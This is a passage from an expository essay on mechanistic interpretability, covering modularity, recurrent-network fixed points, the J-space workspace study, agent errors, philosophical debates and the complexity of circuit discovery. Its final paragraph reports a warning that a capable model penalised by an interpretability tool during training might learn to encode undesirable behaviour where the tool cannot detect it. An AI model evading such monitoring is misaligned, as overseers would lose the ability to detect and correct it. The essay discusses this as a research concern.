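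The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021), Róbert Csordás and colleagues looked for the weights responsible for particular functions and found that common networks often fail to reuse them. A network that has to add two different sets of inputs may learn addition twice, in largely different weights. An investigator who expected to find a single part for addition would be wrong, because this network has more than one.

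A clustering score is thus useful for deciding which parts of a network to study, but it is poor evidence about what tasks the clusters perform until someone tests them. A network with little clustering may still have different parts that perform different tasks.

### Explaining a network by its states

In *Opening the Black Box* (2013), David Sussillo and Omri Barak explained trained recurrent networks without looking for clusters or assigning functions to units. A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself at every step, so its activity depends on earlier inputs.

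One of these networks had to remember three bits. It had three input channels, each silent except for occasional positive or negative pulses, and three outputs. Each output had to show the sign of the last pulse on its own channel, regardless of pulses on the other two.

An equation for a single bit shows how a network can do this. Let *x* be the stored value, and let it change at the rate

*x* − *x*³ + input.

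Without input, the rate is zero at −1, 0 and 1, so *x* does not change at these fixed points. If something nudges *x* from 1 to 1.1, the rate becomes −0.231 and *x* falls back. If it nudges *x* from 0 to 0.1, the rate becomes 0.099 and *x* moves further away. So 1 and −1 are stable and can serve as memories, while 0 is the boundary between them. To change the memory from −1 to 1, a steady input has to be stronger than about 0.385 and last long enough to push *x* past 0.

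In a network, the stored value need not belong to any one unit. Suppose two units hold two bits in the following way:

| First bit | Second bit | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The network stores the first bit as the sum of its two units' activations and the second as unit 1's activation minus unit 2's. Silencing unit 1 erases both bits when they are equal and has no effect when they differ. The network only stores the bits, but an experimenter might conclude from this result that unit 1 detects whether they are equal.

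Sussillo and Barak's network had many more units, so they could not find its fixed points by hand. They defined a measure of how fast the whole network's state is changing and had a program search for states where this measure was zero or very small. They then approximated the network around each of these states with a linear network, which shows whether a small disturbance in a given direction grows or dies away.

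They found eight stable states, one for each combination of three bits, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube. Between them were saddle points, which pull the state in from most directions but push it away in one or a few. A pulse drives the network from one corner past a saddle, after which it settles into the next corner. If three bits followed the equation above independently, there would be 27 fixed points, including the eight corners and one saddle on each of the cube's twelve edges.

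This explains what the network remembers, how it switches, and why a pulse that is too weak leaves the memory unchanged, without giving any individual unit a task. Functional decomposition is still possible because the behaviour divides into three bits, but each bit is a direction in the space of all the units' activations. The explanation also starts from the units and their weights, so it is closely related to the dynamic mechanistic explanations that Bechtel and Abrahamsen described for biological clocks.

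Later work suggests that fixed points are sometimes a better level of description than units. Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained thousands of recurrent networks of different designs on a few tasks, including the three-bit memory. The geometry of the networks' activity varied a good deal with their design, but the fixed points and the transitions between them were often arranged in the same way. Ann Huang and colleagues (2025) compared 3,400 recurrent networks and found that harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike.

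Parts can also reappear in a network's dynamics. Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained networks on many tasks at once and found that several tasks shared what they called dynamical motifs, such as a ring of stable states that holds a direction in memory. When the units' activations could not be negative, clusters of units carried out the motifs, and damaging a cluster impaired the tasks that depended on its motif. Explaining a network's dynamics first may therefore help researchers find its parts.

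The method is harder to apply to language models. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so researchers can ask where its state would settle. In most language models, each layer has its own weights, and a word fragment passes through each layer only once.

The dynamics of training might also explain why a network ends up with the organization it has. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue for a theory of these dynamics that predicts coarse statistics, such as how performance changes with size, and leaves out most of the detail. They compare this theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two to support each other. They see complexity, rather than a lack of access, as the main obstacle. Such a theory could succeed without explaining how a particular model answers a particular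 question.

### A shared space in language models

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a form of organization that is neither a set of modules nor an undivided whole. They took the idea from global workspace theory, a theory of the brain in which many specialized processes work separately and a small amount of information at a time enters a shared space that all of them can read from. They investigated whether language models have something that does the same job, but took no position on whether the models have experiences.

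The researchers looked for this space in the running total to which each layer of a model adds its output. For each word or word fragment in the vocabulary, they first computed how a small change in the running total at a given layer would affect the model's tendency to produce it, immediately or later. They then averaged this effect over 1,000 texts.

Averaging removes effects that depend on the context. Suppose the running total has only two numbers. Raising the first increases the score for "spider" by 1 in every text, while raising the second increases it by 2 in half of the texts and decreases it by 2 in the rest. The average effect is (1, 0), so the direction for "spider" involves only the first number.

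Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects. The J-space consists of everything that combines a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. Without this limit, almost any activity would belong to the J-space, because the vocabulary has more words than the running total has dimensions.

The method guarantees some connection between the J-space and what a model says, so experiments on words the model never says are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction and changed nothing else, the answer became "6". Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the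 expected answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

A swap might work simply because the direction for "ant" includes some of the direction for "6". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the intermediate word took effect in earlier layers, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, which is hard to explain if the swap worked only through the answer's direction.

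The researchers also used a separate method to measure each intermediate idea, averaging the network's activity over prompts that implied it. They then split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder outside it. The part inside made up about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed it on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the change from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

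If the J-space is shared, different computations should be able to use the same content. In one test, the researchers replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent. All the answers changed to fit China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

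Other computations don't depend on the J-space. While Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently had the information about the language in at least two forms, and the task determined which one it used.

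Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each position showed a similar division. The strongest form of this removal reduced the score on questions with an unspoken intermediate step to nearly zero, but hardly affected the model's ability to judge whether a review was positive or find an answer in a text. The removal harmed arithmetic performance less when the model wrote out its steps, probably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own output.

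The J-space behaves like a workspace only from a little over a third of the way through the model to shortly before the end. Within that range, about 25 directions are typically active at once, and they never account for more than a tenth of the variation in activity. A small group of attention heads seems to carry this content from one word to later ones. Silencing these heads reduced the model's ability to report a concept planted in its activity from 54 to 9 per cent, but changed its most likely next word at only 5 per cent of positions. Silencing randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not reduce the reports.

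The J-space shares its units with all the other activity in the same layers, so this division of labour is not between separate parts of the network, and a program that clustered units by their connections might not find the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues also say they have no evidence that the rest of the model consists of distinct modules. The result therefore supports only part of the analogy with the brain.

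The study states several other limits. The lens can name only ideas with single-token names, so "prompt injection" appears as two unrelated words. It lists the ideas that are present without showing how the model combines them, and the lists sometimes make no sense. The researchers don't know what causes something to enter the space, and they can't predict which tasks will need it. They have mostly found where intermediate results are and what uses them, not how the model computes them.

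Outside researchers have reproduced several of the findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that a different method, which measures how much information components carry jointly but not separately, also picks out the middle layers. It adds that the workspace result covers a single pass through the model and so does not establish the feedback that some theories of consciousness require. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the J-spaces of language and vision models have approximately the same shape once one is rotated. This is evidence for a common geometry, but not evidence that the space does the same job in both.

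Anthropic also invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory for the brain and responded in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They had discussed the work with one of its researchers while it was in progress, and it changed partly in response to their questions, so their assessment is expert but not fully independent. *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, objects that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. That objection doesn't apply to the swap experiments, because they could have failed to change the model's behavior.

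### When a model acts over many steps

In all these experiments, the researchers hold the input fixed while they intervene. This is difficult when a model works as an agent, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that use websites and sometimes try to use buttons or search boxes that don't exist.

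They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on live websites for up to ten steps per task. At each step they gave it a list of the actions available on the page and told it to choose one. Over 300 episodes, 32.6 per cent of the model's 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, when the task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, the model tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, although it could have clicked a link marked "Shop".

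The invented actions would usually have made sense on a different website. In the later layers, the model's activity pointed to words such as "Search", "Find" or "Explore", whether or not the page offered those actions. The researchers could also partly predict invented actions before the model had written anything. They trained a probe, a simple formula that uses one layer's activity to predict whether the next action will be invented. Given one invented and one valid action, the probe would rate the invented one as more likely to be invented about 80 per cent of the time.

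Changing the activity along a direction found by such a probe prevented most of the errors, while adjusting the strength of attention heads and feed-forward blocks prevented far fewer. Feed-forward blocks are the units in each layer that process each word fragment separately.

| Intervention | Invented actions corrected | Valid actions spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Steering along a probe's direction | 85% | 7% |
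| Amplifying all heads in layer 22 and halving the feed-forward blocks in layers 22–24 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| The same, but also amplifying all heads in layer 27 | 5.9% | 27.6% |
| Amplifying the ten heads with the largest measured effects and halving three feed-forward blocks | 4.4% | 3.5% |

If these rates held for all the actions, steering would reduce the share that are invented from about 33% to about 10%, and the best change to heads and blocks would reduce it only to about 31%.

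Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread over many components. The table supports this for whole heads and blocks, but these may be the wrong parts to examine. Many components could each contribute a little to one direction, so that the decision is distributed over them but still has a simple form. However, the direction they found is not general. When they changed the text format of the list of actions, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. In a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text, the features that best separated the two kinds of action had no clear connection with the error.

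The source of a decision also varied from step to step. Scrambling the model's representation of the list often changed its choice, as expected if it was reading the list. But in half of the valid steps, the model had used the same item earlier and could recover it from the record of its past actions. An experiment that scrambled only the list representation would miss this second source.

Comparing a failed run with a successful one is harder still, because the two usually involve different pages, tasks and histories. The researchers tried to make matching pairs by deleting the valid action that the model had chosen and running the model again. The model invented an action in only 38 per cent of these cases. By the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action only 28 per cent of the time, and the pages they had reached shared only about half their words. After that, a difference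 in the model's activity might come from the deletion or from the new page.

An explanation of such a failure may therefore have to include the website as well as the model. Researchers could regain some control by replaying a recorded site, but a recording contains only pages someone has already visited, and the model may try to open others. They can still study a single step in isolation, much as a biochemist studies one reaction in a test tube. To explain a whole run, they would also have to trace how each action changes the page and how that change affects the next action.

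## Arguments over the limits of mechanistic understanding of neural networks

Experiments on trained networks have had partial successes, and people draw opposite conclusions from them. Some philosophers think researchers should keep using the strategies that worked in biology, while some AI researchers think the whole search for mechanisms is a mistake. The two groups agree on most of the experimental facts and differ mainly over what an explanation has to achieve.

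### Treating a network like an organism

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the philosophers Kästner and Crook argue that people should investigate a sufficiently complex AI system as they would an organism. Most tools for explaining AI address one narrow question, such as which parts of an input influenced a decision. Kästner and Crook think that answers to such questions, however many, don't explain how the whole system works. They recommend using decomposition, localization and recomposition together, as biologists do.

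Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers generated the image that most strongly activated each unit in the first five layers and sorted the units into families by what they responded to. They then traced the connections from units that seemed to detect curves back to the input. Units for simple stripes fed units for rough lines, which fed units for lines and slight curves, which fed the curve detectors. To check that the curve detectors didn't respond only to particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fillings. One researcher also set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the same plan, and this network responded to test images much as InceptionV1 did.

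The hand-built network is the strongest evidence here, because someone who had misunderstood what each family contributes could still have predicted the effect of removing it, but probably could not have built a working copy. However, the circuit has only about 50,000 weights. Rabiza (2026) notes in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that the whole network has five to six million, so the circuit is about 1 per cent of it. Images are also a favourable case, because engineers designed this type of network to build complex shapes from simple ones.

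Kästner and Crook, like Rabiza, do not expect the parts of a network to be obvious. They allow a part to be a circuit or a pattern of activity spread over many units, as long as it is stable and helps to explain the behaviour. Localization then means assigning a task to a pattern instead of a place. The philosopher Kathleen Creel doubted that a map of a network's components would help when the components are tiny, simple and numerous. Rabiza replies that researchers can choose larger components.

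This flexibility lets researchers use the strategy on distributed networks, but, as with Ylikoski's broad notion of localization, it also makes failure hard to recognize. Kästner and Crook consider the worry that people may lack the concepts to describe what a network does, and reply that scientists have always invented concepts when they needed them. But the historical record overrepresents systems that scientists managed to explain, and Kästner and Crook don't say what result would persuade them that a network had no useful parts.

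Rabiza concedes more, writing that complex networks may resemble non-decomposable systems, in which each component's behaviour depends heavily on many others. He adds that mechanistic analysis may never get beyond small subsystems. Where dividing a network into parts isn't feasible, he suggests explaining its behaviour by the overall structure of its connections. This seems less promising for trained networks than for epidemics. In a standard layer, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so the pattern of connections is the same whatever the network has learned, and only the weights differ.

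### The case against looking for mechanisms

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistaken assumption. Their case includes claims about complex systems in general and about what the field has produced, which need separate answers.

Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should start from the higher-level properties of neural networks, as scientists often do with other complex systems. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many units that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthens or weakens those patterns.

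Williams and colleagues reply that mechanistic explanation has never required starting at the lowest level. An explanation of a brain circuit can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity. Another explanation can account for the firing itself by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Neither is more mechanistic, so they think interpretability researchers can fairly reject the charge of reductionism.

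The weather example supports them, because forecasting programs still explain a whole by its parts. The programs ignore molecules, but they divide the atmosphere into blocks many kilometres across and calculate what passes between the blocks. A pattern of activity across many units could be a part in the same sense. Representation engineering can do without the rest of the mechanism, since someone can strengthen an "honesty" pattern without knowing what produces it or what later layers do with it. That may be enough for someone who only wants to control the model.

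Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. They take this as a sign that organization matters more than individual components. But self-repair makes such results ambiguous, because the remaining layers can compensate for the missing one even if it did a lot in the intact model.

Their argument from compression is harder to answer. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might fill a kilobyte, a billion times less. They say that if such a short explanation were enough, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model.

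This argument is persuasive if one explanation has to cover everything the model does, but much less so for a single behaviour. Suppose a network has memorized 10,000 random ten-digit telephone numbers. The list takes up about 40 kilobytes and can't be compressed further, because the digits are random. A paragraph might still explain how the network gets from a name to a number, even though it would leave out the numbers themselves and so wouldn't help anyone shrink the network.

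A collection of such accounts could be enormous and still be useful if people could understand each one without reading the others. This depends on how separate the mechanisms are. The compression argument is therefore strongest for networks that don't decompose, but it can't be used to show that a network is one of these.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that short explanations leave out exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases. This seems right, because an account that correctly describes 99.9 per cent of a million requests leaves 1,000 undescribed and may not show which ones they are.

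Kästner and Crook describe a case in which studying the mechanism helped researchers understand exceptions. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing would not have suggested this. But researchers found units in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made similar ones easy to predict. The discovery did not show that CLIP had no other weaknesses. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much of a model they examined. For example, researchers should report that they found no circuit for deception among the connections with the top 10 per cent of scores, not that the model has no such circuit.

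The rest of the AI Frontiers essay is about the field's record, which Hendrycks and Hiscott consider so poor that funders should scale the work down. They give these examples, among others:

- Maps of the pixels that influenced a decision barely changed when researchers set some of a model's layers to random values.
- A unit in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, until researchers tried a different set of texts.
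- Researchers spent months on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and found components involved in one task. Their account worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.
- In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results. They had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

These failures are evidence against different things. Pixel maps don't identify a network's parts, and Rabiza accepts that they are not complete mechanistic explanations on their own. The BERT result is a reason not to treat single units as parts. The Chinchilla result shows that the description was incomplete. The autoencoder result is about usefulness. A simple detector can outperform a dictionary of features at one task without explaining anything about the model.

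The record has also improved since May 2025. Researchers have decomposed the weights of a whole language model, though a tiny one, and changed larger models' answers in specific, predicted ways by swapping an intermediate idea. The essay's claim that returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is now too strong, but its point about cost still holds. Barez and colleagues report that training cross-layer transcoders for a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of hours of processor time, and they consider the largest models out of reach for now. This is a good reason to think carefully about how much to spend, but weaker evidence about what is possible, since biochemists also spent decades studying fermentation while misunderstanding how its steps fit together.

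### One decomposition or many?

Williams and colleagues draw on the philosophy of mechanisms to make two suggestions for improving the search. The first is to follow Bechtel in looking down, around and up. They argue that a model's behaviour shows what needs explaining and helps to narrow down the possible mechanisms, particularly when researchers map unusual cases and patterns of error. They are replying to interpretability researchers, who often contrast a model's inner workings with its behaviour as if studying behaviour were a cruder method.

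In arithmetic, for example, a model that answers 58 + 67 with 115 has probably added the columns separately and lost the carried 1, while one that answers 124 may be estimating. One such error proves nothing, but from a few hundred, a researcher would know what kind of circuit to look for.

The second suggestion is to give up the idea of One True Decomposition. Researchers often write as if a network had a single correct set of features, so they treat feature splitting as a defect. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which division is the real one. They recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that different purposes call for different and sometimes cross-cutting models. Controlling a network, for example, may require a different decomposition from detecting deception in it. In their view, a good decomposition helps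 people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

The comparison with biology only partly supports pluralism. A biologist can accept both organs and cells as parts of the body because organs are made of cells. It doesn't follow that two rival ways of dividing a system at the same level can both be right. Suppose one account says that a model recalls facts about spaniels and terriers through a shared "dog" part, and another says that each breed has its own part. Changing a shared part should alter the model's answers about both breeds, while changing a part used only for spaniels should not affect its answers about terriers. An experiment can decide between these accounts, so pluralism gives no reason to keep both.

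If two accounts agree about the result of every possible intervention, pluralism is reasonable, and researchers lose nothing by choosing the more convenient account. Pluralism lowers the standard only when people use it to excuse accounts that disagree about experiments nobody has done yet. People are tempted to do this because several accounts often pass the usual tests.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, seem to take the opposite view. They hold that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour, in the computations that lead from input to output, and that researchers can extract it. They call the ideal version the "ur-explanation" and argue that each network has only one.

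This gives researchers a definite goal. An account is "explanatorily faithful", in their terms, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the network's activations at each layer. Matching the final output is not enough. For example, one program might compute 6 × (3 + 4) by adding first, which gives 7 and then 42, while another multiplies first, which gives 18 and 24 and then 42. Anyone who can see the intermediate values can tell the programs apart, even though the answers are the same.

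Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that such explanations exist by adapting a well-known defence of scientific realism, which holds that the success of our best theories in predicting new results would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. They argue that a network that predicts new data well must likewise have captured some real structure in the world. They then apply this reasoning to researchers' accounts of the network. If an account correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations pass tests for representing something, the account is probably close to the ur-explanation.

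The first step shows less than they need, because a network can capture structure without dividing it among its parts, as the four-unit memory did. The second step makes it likely that an account is roughly right but doesn't rule out a different account that predicts just as well.

Research on networks trained on group operations illustrates the problem. A group is a set of actions that can be combined, such as ways of reordering a pack of cards, and these networks learn which single action has the same effect as two in a row. Barez and colleagues describe how a 2023 paper explained such networks by representation theory, which turns each action into a table of numbers. A second paper, in 2024, found that explanation incomplete and proposed another, based on sorting the actions into equal-sized classes. A third, which Jaburi co-wrote, found both incomplete and offered a broader account that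 includes them. This sequence can be read as progress towards a single explanation, which would fit the view of Ayonrinde and Jaburi. But the first two accounts were found incomplete even though each came from careful work on small networks.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's disagreement with Williams and colleagues is smaller than it looks. They point out that every network has one perfectly accurate explanation, a record of each multiplication and addition it performs, which is usually too long to be useful. A useful explanation has to leave things out, and they accept that what it should leave out depends on people's existing concepts and goals. People can therefore describe a network's one definite computation in many good ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add to this pluralism the requirement that each description fit the computation layer by layer.

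Ayonrinde and Jaburi also state the assumption behind the whole project, which they call the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism." It holds that, given good enough explanations, people can understand everything important about how such systems behave, or, in its weaker form, most of it. The alternative is that networks rely on "alien concepts" that no explanation could make clear to a human. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue for the principle but leave it to others to prove or refute.

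They do suggest that an explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights, but this requirement still allows explanations too long for anyone to read. If an explanation's length in words were the square root of the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would need a million words, or about ten long books. If the length were instead the number of weights raised to the power 0.9, it would still grow more slowly than the model, but the same model would need 63 billion words, which would take about 480 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break.

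### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if good explanations exist, they may be too hard to find. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, examines how the work of finding circuits grows with the size of the network. Williams and colleagues list it among the significant critiques of the field.

Adolfi and colleagues studied layered networks without attention heads. They proved that many versions of the task are intractable, meaning that no method can solve every case in time that grows as a fixed power of the network's size, unless a widely held conjecture in mathematics is false. Many of these problems stay intractable even when certain features of the network or circuit are small, or when an approximate answer would do. Some more modest questions are tractable.

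A small example, not theirs, shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose five middle units, A to E, are all active on some input. Each of four checking units switches on if at least one middle unit connected to it is active, and the output switches on only if all four checking units are on.

| Middle unit | Checking units it can switch on |
|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 |
| B | 3 and 4 |
| C | 1 and 3 |
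| D | 2 |
| E | 4 |

The smallest set of middle units that keeps the output on is A and B. An investigator who tries removing the units one at a time, in alphabetical order, can remove A and then B, but the output then needs all three remaining units, C, D and E. The search therefore stops with three units instead of two. Working backwards from E would have found the smaller set.

Finding the smallest set in a large network of this kind is the set cover problem, which computer scientists have known to be intractable in this sense since the 1970s. Any set cover problem can be turned into a network like the one above, so a fast method that always found the smallest circuit would also solve every set cover problem quickly. Finding a circuit from which no single unit can be removed is much easier. For 100 units and one input, it takes at most about 5,000 tests, but as the example shows, the result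 may depend on the order of the tests.

These proofs concern the worst case. A problem is intractable if no fast method works on every network, and the networks used in the proofs can be ones designed to be difficult. Trained networks may be easier to analyze. Programs that check computer chip designs routinely solve large problems of a type that is also intractable in general. Researchers don't always need the smallest circuit either. Kevin Wang and colleagues found a useful set of 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small without trying more than a tiny fraction of the roughly 3 × 10²⁸ possible sets of that size.

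Such searches are heuristics in Bechtel and Richardson's sense, so they are not guaranteed to succeed. How much this matters depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know how a model completes a sentence can accept a circuit that is slightly too large, but a method that usually works is not enough to certify that a model has no circuit for some dangerous behaviour, because it may miss that circuit.

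### What full access changes

Neuroscientists face the same difficulties with much less information. Kästner and Crook therefore think researchers have a better chance of explaining artificial networks than brains, and artificial networks do have most of the practical advantages as objects of study.

| Obstacle | In a brain | In an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown connections | Anatomists have traced only some, and rarely know their strengths | Researchers can read every weight |
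| Incomplete recording | Electrodes reach a small share of the cells | Researchers can record every activation |
| Experiments that nobody can repeat exactly | Most lesions are permanent, and no two are the same | Researchers can undo any change and run the same input again |
| Unknown history | Nobody has a full record of what a brain learned from | Developers can keep the training data and save copies during training |

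This kind of access removes several reasons for doubt that arose in brain research. Researchers do not have to wonder whether damage to a unit also cut fibres passing through it, or whether a striking result came from one unusual patient.

Researchers can't tell from a neural network's architecture which parts to look for. In the brain, an anatomist can see that some areas differ from others in their layers of cells, and can compare them across related species. Hubel and Wiesel knew roughly where to put their electrodes because of Munk's damage experiments. In an artificial network, the units in a layer all start out alike apart from their random weights, and engineers chose the layers and attention heads because they train well and run fast.

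Comparing several networks might partly make up for the lack of an evolved anatomy. If the same structure appears each time researchers train a network from a new random start, it is probably not an accident. Kästner and Crook cite a principle proposed by Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, which implies that systems that perform a complex task efficiently should come to work in similar ways. Ann Huang and colleagues found such convergence in the dynamics of recurrent networks but not in their weights, so the principle may hold only for some kinds of parts.

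Access to a network's internals does not reduce the number of possible experiments. A dictionary of a million features contains about 500 billion pairs. At a thousand tests a second, silencing every pair once on a single prompt would take about 16 years, and silencing every group of three would take more than five million years, so researchers still have to guess which combinations matter.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the situation to a biologist knowing every reaction in every cell of the body and still not understanding the body. This is what one should expect if understanding depends on choosing what to leave out, though they see it as a paradox. They also note that many AI systems let a model use tools, call it repeatedly or combine it with other models, so the model's weights alone may not explain what such a system does.

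Artificial networks are unusual in that people can change how they are trained, which could make them easier or harder to understand. Kästner and Crook expect developers to be able to build models that are easier to investigate, and rewarding separate clusters during training has already helped. But Barez and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn to encode information in ways that published tools can't detect. If a developer used such a tool during training and penalized the model whenever the tool detected something undesirable, the model could learn to do the same things in a way the tool misses.
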